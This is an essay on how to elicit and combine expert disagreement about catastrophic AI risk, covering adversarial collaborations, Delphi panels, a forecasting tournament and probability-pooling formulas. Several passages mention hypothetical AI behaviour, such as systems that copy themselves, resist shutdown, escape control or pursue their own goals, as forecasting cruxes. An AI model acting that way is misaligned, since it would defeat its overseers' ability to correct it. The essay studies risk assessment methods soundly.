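| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find the three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Blake's view would hardly change whether or not evaluators found the abilities. If they did, Yael would become more worried and the two would be further apart. The gap would narrow only if evaluators found nothing, because Yael would then become less worried. This is the more likely outcome, since the compromise probability of a finding is about 22%. On the logarithmic scale, their disagreement should shrink by 5.35% on average, which the researchers convert to 1.22 of the 22.7 points. Weighting the gaps in the table directly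 gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

The more basic reason the figure is so small is that consistent forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to move in a particular direction. If they did, they should move them now. Yael puts the chance that evaluators will find something at 31.5%, and Yael's two possible future forecasts, weighted by that chance, average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. If 31.5% is right, the expected gap doesn't shrink. If Blake's 15% is right, Yael will probably be reassured, and the gap should shrink by about 1.8 points. The whole reduction comes from their disagreement about whether evaluators will find anything. If two people agree on how likely an event is, learning whether it happened can't bring their forecasts closer on average in percentage points, however dramatic the event would be.

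A good crux therefore requires people to disagree about how likely an event is and to care about the answer. The sceptics' low forecasts make that difficult. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever put it at 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest other reasons. Events by 2030 may be weak evidence about 2100, and the participants may have missed better questions. People also read the same question differently. When asked to imagine an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture harmless behaviour that technically qualifies. The researchers also asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how much several surprises together would change anyone's view.

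Some results that the sceptics thought unlikely would still sharply raise their estimate of the risk, and the study calls these "red flags". The median sceptic gave evaluators only a 1% chance of finding the three abilities, but would put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if they did, ten times the group's starting median. When the researchers recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the concerned group's higher odds of a finding, the median score rose about 120-fold. If the concerned group is right about what AI will soon be able to do, the sceptics will revise their estimates much more than they expect.

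The camps also differed over whose change of mind would matter. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group found this the most informative of the questions resolving by then, with a median score of 2.43% of the maximum, while the median sceptic's score was zero. The answer would be expected to drive the camps further apart, because most participants expected the researchers to stay worried, and that would make the concerned group more worried. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

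### Agreement about the distant future

Since events before 2030 explained so little, the researchers turned to longer-term expectations. They asked about a wider range of outcomes, where a "bad outcome" could be extinction, the loss of half the human population or a severe drop in life satisfaction. These are the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
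| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 70% | 60% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups agree almost completely that very capable AI is coming this century. Their estimates of the chance of a bad outcome over the next thousand years are also fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expects most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expect most of it later. The sceptics think that some important tasks will continue to need people, that robots will lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use a powerful system even after someone has built it.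 They put the chance of that last possibility at 20.4%, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

This agreement is less solid than it looks, because it depends on adding extinction to much milder harms and on forecasts for a period that nobody has a track record of predicting. But it does change what the argument is about. A sceptic who expects serious trouble in the 2200s accepts that AI can be dangerous, and may well support research that would take decades to produce results.

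Rosenberg and colleagues' fourth explanation was that the two camps' different dates came from different habits of reasoning. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would keep living safely beside something cleverer than themselves.

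Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed that diagnosis. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, so the concerned group's style of argument may come from its position and not from a general taste for theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. This reader thought that an argument's failure to raise proven forecasters' estimates even to 1% or 2% was strong evidence against it, especially since people in AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right. The warning about motive is fair, but the forecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within two years, so their resistance is weaker evidence than the reader supposed.

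### Two rival forecasts and a joint essay

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay that *Asterisk* published in November 2025, came from a less formal collaboration. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology* instead compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades.

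The project grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini took part in an attempt to find strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they couldn't find any. Carlini then brought the group together and wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, who revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. This resembles the method's first step, with Carlini as go-between, but the project had no test, and nobody had to predict a result.

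Most of their agreement about the future depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They all think AI will behave like a normal technology until something close to strong AGI exists, and that the world will be far from normal if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their own view would then have failed or stopped being useful, which is the closest the essay comes to stating in advance what a result would mean.

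The group expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* camp agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. None of the five would be very surprised if an AI system at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. Yet they thought AI might match the best human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Both camps had allowed for such progress, so a high score alone gives neither much reason to change its mind.

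The two camps differed over what high benchmark scores mean. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can score very well on programming problems without being able to replace a programmer, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also doubt that a laboratory can produce strong AGI by scaling up models. They think AI systems would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. The *AI 2027* side expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

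The two sides found it easier to agree on policy:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during and after training.
- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and build enough expertise to follow the industry.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
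- Alignment remains unsolved and deserves more research, but people also need ways of controlling systems that might be misaligned.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvement in AI that a company keeps secret.
- The spread of AI products through the economy is generally good.

Even here, the two camps disagree about how much depends on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as one safeguard among several. The others expect the remaining safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they think strong AGI makes solving alignment essential. The two camps could therefore support the same research budget this year and disagree in five years about whether to deploy a particular system.

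A reader of the essay asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The essay doesn't include an answer, though its authors said they were working together on measurements that would show which of the two futures was approaching. They have listed opinions they share, but they won't have an agreed test until those measurements are ready.

AI systems might take over some of the work that Carlini and the institute's moderators did by hand. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used a language model to draft a group statement from people's written opinions and then revise it in response to their criticisms. Participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those of human mediators. Such a system could help with the first step of an adversarial collaboration, where each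 side must describe the other fairly. It would help less with the later steps, because a statement everyone can endorse may be one that no evidence could contradict. One camp may also reasonably refuse an AI arbiter if the dispute is about whether AI systems can be trusted.

### What a decision-maker gains when nobody moves

A few conversations with critics are unlikely to produce agreement about the risk, given that 22 capable people argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their minds. But someone deciding whether to release a model or support a law often needs agreement only about what to do.

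Suppose a safeguard is justified whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 0.05%. The sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are both above that threshold, so the two camps can support the safeguard without settling their dispute. A more burdensome safeguard might be justified only above 5%, and then the decision depends on whose estimate is right. These thresholds are invented, but a group can work out its own before it asks anyone to debate probabilities. One sceptic in the 2023 study similarly said that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

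The study also gives funders who want the argument to progress a reason to pay for good evaluations, because both camps said they would respond to tests of whether AI can copy itself and resist shutdown. By contrast, the median person in each camp would not have changed their forecast on learning whether American economic growth had averaged 4% a year, or whether AI had become a partisan issue. These were ten-minute forecasts, and some questions may have failed because of poor wording, but arguing about growth is probably an unproductive way to argue about AI risk.

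The forecasts are a much worse guide to whether a particular action would help or harm. Participants who imagined a new law mostly considered what its passage would reveal about the world. A government might regulate AI because something alarming had happened, so a person could expect more danger in a world with the law even if they thought the law itself would help. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore warn against reading these answers as judgments of policies. A group planning to act has to ask its critics instead what the action would change if everything else stayed the same.

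Such answers can also be unreliable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. After an hour's thought about the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting median, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Many concerned participants also said that new policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because governments had begun to take notice. It is worth recording what critics say would change their minds, but they may mispredict their own reactions.

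A narrower dispute should give better results. The 2023 participants argued about the rest of the century, but an organisation usually needs to know about something in the nearer term. Before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, for example, it could have asked supporters and opponents how likely it was that outsiders with no experience of language models would copy it within a year, and what they would recommend in either case. The two sides might have given quite different odds, and the answer mattered directly to whether withholding the model could work. The two students at Brown University copied it in about six months.

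The full method takes too much time for routine use. At the median rates, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours in total, not counting the researchers' time. That could be reasonable for a national law or a company's policy on when to halt development, but a small group with a paper to publish would do better to use only the quickest parts. It could ask one opponent to correct its summary of the objection, then agree with them on a single observation that would make either side reconsider.

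Agreement among opponents is better evidence than agreement among friends, because opponents are less likely to make the same errors. But the choice of opponents affects what they will agree on. All five participants in the Asterisk essay could accept that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. Someone who wants AI development to stop would probably reject that, and so might a worker who expects to lose a job to AI. A government that adopted the essay's list as common ground would still have to ask such people whether they agree with it.

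## Delphi panels that include sceptics

A group can use the Delphi method to consult a hundred people, which is too many to pair each with an opponent for eight weeks. Experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds, and between rounds they see the whole panel's answers and reasons. Anonymity helps critics, since an academic who hopes for a grant can contradict the funder without putting their name to the answer. But the method's inventors wanted it to produce agreement, and a panel may agree only because its dissenters have given in or left.

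### How a Delphi panel works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360.

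Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. A typical panel works like this:

1. The organisers choose experts and send each of them a questionnaire. The experts answer alone, and nobody else on the panel learns who gave which answer.
2. The organisers summarise the answers, often as a median and an interquartile range, which is the range that holds the middle half of the answers. They also pass on the experts' reasons without names.
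3. Each expert reads the summary and either keeps or changes their answer.
4. The organisers repeat the exercise, usually once or twice more, and report the last set of answers as the group's judgement.

Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reduced the Delphi method to three features: anonymity, controlled feedback and a group opinion expressed as a statistic. Because the result is a statistic, the experts don't have to agree on a written statement, and organisers can announce a group judgement while the group is still badly split.

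The feedback step makes dissent more work than agreement. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes inviting people whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. If 20 experts out of 100 think a risk is close to zero and the other 80 think it is substantial, the 20 will always be outside the range and have to justify themselves in every round, while more than half of the 80 can repeat their number without explaining it. Requiring these justifications does ensure that the majority sees the minority's reasons.

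Feedback also makes the answers less independent. Once the experts have seen the median, an error in it can spread to all of them. A group that wants to know how many experts independently doubted its plan therefore needs the first-round figures.

Murray Turoff devised the policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method for disputes about what to do. The organisers look for the strongest opposing positions and choose panellists who are likely to hold them. The panellists propose options, rate how desirable and feasible each one is, and give their reasons. Later rounds concentrate on the options they disagree about. The decision-maker receives the best case for and against each option and still makes the decision.

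A policy Delphi usually suits a group about to act better than a conventional one. Either kind of panel could estimate how likely someone is to misuse a new finding, but a policy panel could also explain why some people would publish it anyway and what would have to change before the others agreed.

### How a panel loses its dissenters

Dalkey found that opinions converged markedly in most cases, with a wide spread in the first round narrowing in each later one. Experts may converge because they learn from each other, as when someone reads a relevant fact they had forgotten in another person's comment and corrects their estimate. They may also converge because they dislike being far from the median, even anonymously, or tire of defending the same view. *Delphi Critique*, a severe review of the method, charged that Delphi results reflected "manipulated group suggestion" and that organisers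 had no systematic way to define or sample experts.

The final spread of estimates doesn't show whether experts learned something or simply gave in to the group. Written reasons help, because an expert who names the argument that changed their estimate has probably learned from it, while one who moves towards the median without comment may not have.

In 1984 Michael Bardecki reported that people with more extreme views were more likely to drop out of a Delphi panel than those near its average, although he gave few details of the study. If that is typical, panels converge partly because people with extreme views leave.

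A Delphi panel can meet its criteria for consensus just because a few dissenters leave. Suppose the organisers declare a consensus when at least 90% of the answers on a five-point scale are within one point of the median and more than 60% are on it. Out of 100 experts, 58 answer 4, 15 answer 3, 15 answer 5, and 12 answer 1 or 2. The median is 4, and the panel fails both tests, with 88% within one point and 58% on the median. If six of the 12 dissenters then leave, the figures rise to 94% and 62%, and the organisers can announce a consensus although nobody has changed their mind.

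Changes in ratings can have the same effect. If all 100 panellists stay, but three dissenters move from 2 to 3 and three others move from 5 to 4, the panel passes with 91% and 61%. Readers who see only the final percentages can't tell whether panellists learned something, conformed or left.

### What 272 experts said about AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of the Delphi method in this field. It had a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

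To qualify, experts needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI research laboratory, safety organisation, think tank or government AI agency, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The panel covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, except in one question about their top concerns.

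For each of those risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no further AI-specific protections, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it.

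In later rounds, experts saw the panel's anonymous comments and histograms of its ratings, below summaries that language models had helped write. The researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers. This probably made experts less likely to drift from their opinions, since keeping an answer took no effort, but it also means that an unchanged answer might reflect either conviction or haste.

These are the five risks with the highest expected severity. The percentages are the panel's average probabilities of catastrophic harm.

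| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | No new protections | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new protections, the experts' average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it was that high for only five, including environmental harm and inequality, but none fell below 5%. The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. The order of the top five means little because their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

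Comparing the two scenarios is also risky because Saeri and colleagues described pragmatic efforts only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask which measures would work, so a regulator could use the results to decide which dangers to study first, but could learn little from them about whether a particular law would help or harm.

### How far the experts agreed

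The researchers tested for consensus only in the experts' ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. The test required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it, although the supplement gives the second figure as 50%. Their answers met the test for 81% of the combinations with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

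Arithmetic explains part of that contrast. A median of 5 on a five-point scale requires about half the panel to have answered 5, so an extreme median nearly guarantees that the 50% condition is met, but the median can be 3 even when few people chose 3.

Saeri and colleagues did not require the probabilities of catastrophe to pass a consensus test. They argue that consensus thresholds don't suit answers given as distributions, which is reasonable. But this leaves readers with averages from experts who, they write, "diverge sharply" over how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

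The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the panellists disagreed. Their average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 people who claimed to know about that risk rated it, the standard deviation of their answers was about 26 percentage points, which is more than the average. A panel in which two thirds answered 5% and one third answered 55% would have almost the same average and a similar spread, but its median would be 5%. The real answers were surely more varied, but most panellists could still have given a figure well below 21.5%.

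The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents the result as experts' judgment, which readers could easily take for a shared opinion. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), does include a useful caution from the researchers that the risks overlap, so their probabilities should not be combined into one total.

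Experts also disagreed about what the scale measured. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good for society overall. Another thought that AI-assisted scams already cost enough to reach the threshold. Someone who considers human extinction from AI a fantasy could therefore still assign a high probability to catastrophe. A commenter on *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post announcing the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. Including that control question would have shown whether the experts were blaming AI for losses they expected anyway.

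### Whether sceptics were on the panel

The entry rules allowed sceptics to join but included no measures to recruit them. An academic who had published three papers arguing that people exaggerate AI risk could have joined. But 269 of the 272 participants qualified through professional experience, which the supplement describes as at least two years of "AI risk work". Few people would spend two years working on a danger they considered imaginary. Only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company.

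The recruitment channels probably skewed the panel towards experts who worry more about AI. The researchers sent 826 trackable invitations to people in their own database and people nominated by other participants, and 163 of those invited completed the survey. As many as 109 of the 272 panellists came through a public self-nomination form or outreach through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominated themselves may be more concerned about AI than other experts are.

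They add that letting experts rate only their own fields may have had a similar effect, because people often specialise in what worries them. For example, 34 people rated environmental harm, which was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts. The researchers had a sensible reason for the rule, since a specialist in privacy may know nothing about biological weapons. But they could have asked each expert to rate two or three other risks chosen at random, then compared insiders' and outsiders' answers.

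All 272 participants chose up to three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among those concerns, but only 20th in the severity ratings by people who claimed to know about it. So specialists don't always rate their own subject as more serious than outsiders do, although choosing top concerns isn't quite the same as rating severity.

The written comments show that some dissenters took part and kept their views after reading the majority's. One called it "wrong-headed" to hold the developers of models responsible for security flaws, because this expert thought the companies that deploy the models were responsible. Another rated regulators as minimally responsible for AI-assisted fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. A third denied that a lack of transparency does much harm in itself. Others changed their ratings. One raised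 the rating of schools' vulnerability to interacting AI agents from minimal to high, explaining that such agents could combine students' private data across platforms. This expert seems to have learned something rather than simply given in to the majority.

Most of this dissent concerned who should act or how to define a risk. Doubts about catastrophe itself are harder to find. The supplement prints five comments on AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. None of the commenters argues that the danger is implausible, and one rebuts that argument after reading it in the summary shown to the panel. The sceptics' case appears only in a sample of the feedback the panel received. According to the summary in that sample, some experts thought current AI systems could not have goals of their own, and one commenter doubts that AI tools can yet create their own goals.

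The researchers chose three to five comments per risk and preferred those that reflected a pattern across several experts. This is a fair way to illustrate what a panel thought, but it usually leaves out objections raised by only one expert, even when they are correct. A decision-maker who wants to find an overlooked flaw needs those objections most.

It isn't clear whether the 58 people who left early were more sceptical than those who stayed. The text of the paper and its supplement doesn't compare the two groups' ratings or show how far ratings moved between rounds. The number of experts listed for each risk includes people who later left, so their early answers may still be in the averages. The researchers have published their data, so someone should be able to check.

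People dropping out probably affected the results less than who was on the panel to begin with. Suppose the average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities came only from people who finished, and a fifth of those who had rated that risk were missing. Even if all of them would have answered zero, including them would lower the average only to about 17%. People who never joined could change the average more. If the 163 who accepted a tracked invitation also averaged 21.5%, and the 663 who did not take part would have averaged 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 8%. The 5% is an assumption, as any figure would be, because nobody asked those who did not take part.

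The panel's size is also a poor measure of how many independent views it contains. The paper's co-authors, many of whom served on the panel, include people already mentioned in this report, such as Stephen Casper, from the LessWrong exchange, and Jessica Newman, from the California and international reviews.

### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. The organisers hadn't picked the superforecasters for their opinions on AI, but most turned out to be sceptical, so the tournament included its main sceptics from the start.

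The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade one another. In the fourth, each team could read another team's reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

Forecasts for 2100 are hard to reward because nobody can score them for decades. So the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years and for explanations that others found persuasive. For long-term questions, they also asked participants to predict what other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded those who came close. This gave participants a reason to understand the other group's views even if they disagreed.

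The two groups' forecasts hardly converged. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12% among the experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters.

That result contrasts with Dalkey's finding that panels usually converge, perhaps because his panellists saw a single group answer, which gave dissenters an obvious position to move towards. Tournament participants belonged to two recognisable camps, so a sceptic could see that many other capable people were sceptical too. If this explanation is right, the persistent gap is partly a product of the tournament's design, and much of the agreement on ordinary panels may come from showing everyone the same median.

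The tournament and the 2025 panel can't be compared directly. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophes by 2030, but those were for events that would kill about 800 million people. Their own threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion, so much of the difference must come from the definitions. They also accept that AI specialists may be worse than proven forecasters at giving probabilities that match how often events happen.

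The introduction to the 2026 paper contains a small error that shows how easily a summary can leave out a panel's sceptics. It reports that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that figure was the AI experts' median. The sentence doesn't mention that the superforecasters, who made up more than half the participants, disagreed.

### Keeping disagreement visible

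Organisers can protect dissent most effectively when they recruit. They can reserve places for sceptics and decide in advance who qualifies, such as anyone who has publicly put the risk below 1%. But a single average is then almost meaningless, because it depends on the quota the organisers chose. If concerned experts say 20% and sceptics say 0.1%, the average is 16% when sceptics hold a fifth of the places and 10% when they hold half. Organisers should therefore report the two groups separately, as the tournament did.

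Organisers could ask people who decline an invitation to the panel for just their estimate of the main risk. Answering would take each of them a minute, and comparing their answers with the panel's would show whether the panel differs from the field it is supposed to represent.

A chart with one dot for each expert would show whether an average of 20% reflects general agreement or a minority with very high estimates. If space is short, reporting the median and interquartile range beside the average would give much of the same information. Publishing the first round as well as the last lets readers see how much the experts changed their estimates after feedback.

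Dissenters should also be able to explain themselves in their own words. The organisers could offer half a page to anyone whose final answer is far from the median and ask someone in the majority to reply, whereas traditionally only outliers have to justify themselves. The international AI safety review already offers its advisory panel something similar. Even on an anonymous panel, colleagues in a small field may recognise a dissenter by an unusual argument, so dissenters should see the final wording and be free to withdraw their statement.

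When a panellist leaves, the organisers can keep their last answers and run the consensus test with and without those answers. In the earlier example, the apparent consensus of 94% would fall back to 88% once the six who left were counted. A short exit question would also show whether people left because they were too busy or because they thought the questions absurd.

A decision-maker still can't tell from this which side is right. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration might settle some of the disagreements their panel exposed, and propose a separate Delphi study of which protections would work. A policy Delphi would suit that study well, because people who agree about a danger often disagree about the remedy.

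A small organisation can use the method without recruiting hundreds of people. A group that is unsure whether to publish a finding could send a one-page description to eight people, at least three of whom already doubt that such work should be public. It would ask each person privately how likely one specific harm is and why, share all eight answers with the panel without names, and then ask them all again. The process might take a week. If five people still say 2% and three still say 40%, the average of about 16% is far from everyone's estimate, and the group should find out what the three are worried about before it publishes.

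## How objections are weighed

If three people on a panel of eight are worried, the group needs to decide how to interpret the eight estimates and whether the three are right. It can use a formula to combine the estimates, but not to determine whether an objection is sound.

### One dispute, several answers

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned camp's final median for the risk of an AI catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The plain average of the two is 10%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, also called logarithmic pooling, which the study's researchers used to find their compromise probabilities. The odds are 0.25 for the concerned camp and about 0.0012 for the sceptics, and the square root of their product is 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

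As in a Delphi panel, the answer also depends on what share of the seats each camp holds. The table assumes that everyone gives their camp's figure.

| Panel | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four concerned members to each sceptic | 16% | 7.9% | 20% |
| Equal numbers | 10% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Four sceptics to each concerned member | 4.1% | 0.35% | 0.12% |

Each person's estimate stays the same throughout the table, but the panel's estimate ranges from 0.12% to 20%. If a safeguard is worth having only when the risk is above 5%, five of the nine combinations of panel and formula support it. Whoever chooses the panel and the formula can therefore decide the outcome before any discussion, perhaps without realising it.

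### What each formula assumes

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically beats the plain average on real-world data, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts' low probabilities. The same work reports that the plain average often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit past data too closely.

Giving weight to low probabilities has drawbacks as well as benefits when people can't estimate them well. Suppose a group had pooled a forecast of 20% with that of the sceptic who went from 0.000001% to 0.0001% during a single call. The sceptic's change would have raised the geometric mean tenfold, from about 0.005% to 0.05%, while the average would have stayed at about 10%. The geometric mean should be used carefully because it can change this much over a difference the forecaster had barely thought about.

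Logarithmic pooling is also externally Bayesian, which *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes as roughly meaning that the result is the same whether experts update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose both camps accept that a test result triples the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean rises to 4.9% in either order. The average is 22% if the camps update first, but 25% if the group averages first.

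But logarithmic pooling can give a different answer when someone splits up the question. Suppose the concerned camp's 20% consists of 19% for AI that escapes control and 1% for deliberate misuse, while the sceptics' 0.12% consists of 0.01% and 0.11% for the same two dangers. Pooling each danger separately and adding the results gives 0.8%, about half the 1.7% from pooling the totals. The average is 10% either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can have both properties. It also notes the objection that formulas shouldn't be judged this way, because a pooled figure isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

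A better test is whether the formula suits the reason the experts disagree. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out when each of several formulas gives the correct probability, then simulated how much worse the results are with the wrong one. Averaging is correct when one of several alternative accounts applies and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds is correct when experts start from the same prior probability and have independent evidence, as long as the result is corrected for counting that prior more than once.

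Multiplying the two camps' odds gives 0.03% if both started from a prior of 50%, but 2.9% if both started from 1%. The camps don't share a prior, however, because they disagree about which claim is the extraordinary one. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that geometric pooling can match what a rational person would conclude from learning other people's opinions, whereas averaging can't except in trivial cases. The contrast with averaging assumes a common prior, so the result is of limited use here.

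The dispute about AI catastrophe looks more like a choice between two accounts of the world, which favours an average weighted by the decision-maker's confidence that the concerned camp has the right account. With these figures, the risk exceeds 5% whenever that confidence is above about 25%. The group can then discuss whether the concerned camp deserves that much trust, which is easier than discussing whether to use square roots.

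A single probability can also hide why someone gave it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately, and treating the rest as ignorance. He imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If neither has any evidence against it, the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, and their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% (1 − 0.85 × 0.8). If the remainder is instead evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula.

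Lohn admits that these methods can produce strange results and may be less accurate than ordinary probabilities. His two questions are still worth asking, because two sceptics may both put the risk at 0.1% for different reasons. One may have a strong argument that people would stop a dangerous system, while the other may have seen no good argument that one will appear. New evidence of danger should change the second sceptic's estimate much more.

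A small group can calculate the average, geometric mean and median of its advisers' answers and see whether they lead to the same decision. If they don't, the group should choose a formula by asking why the advisers disagree. Ideally, it would have chosen the formula before seeing the answers.

### Weighting people by past accuracy

Instead of counting everyone equally, a group could give more weight to people who have been right before. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Experts answer the question of interest along with a set of test questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. They give ranges instead of single figures, and the organisers score them on two things:

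- Calibration measures whether the truth falls inside their ranges as often as they claim. If an expert gives twenty ranges and is 90% sure of each, about two should miss. A well-calibrated expert would miss three or more about a third of the time, but eight or more only about once in 2,400 attempts, so an expert with eight misses gets almost no weight.
- Information measures how narrow the ranges are. Someone who says that a price will be between one cent and a million dollars is always right and never useful.

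The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and an expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight. The full model divides each answer into more than two parts, but the principle is the same. Supporters report that these weights usually beat equal weighting, while critics say that much of the advantage disappears on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

The method also needs test questions that resemble the real one. There is no set of past cases showing whether advanced AI destroys humanity, so the closest substitute is a record of forecasts about AI progress and other short-term matters.

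### What the 2022 forecasts got right

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares how superforecasters and experts did. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
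|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
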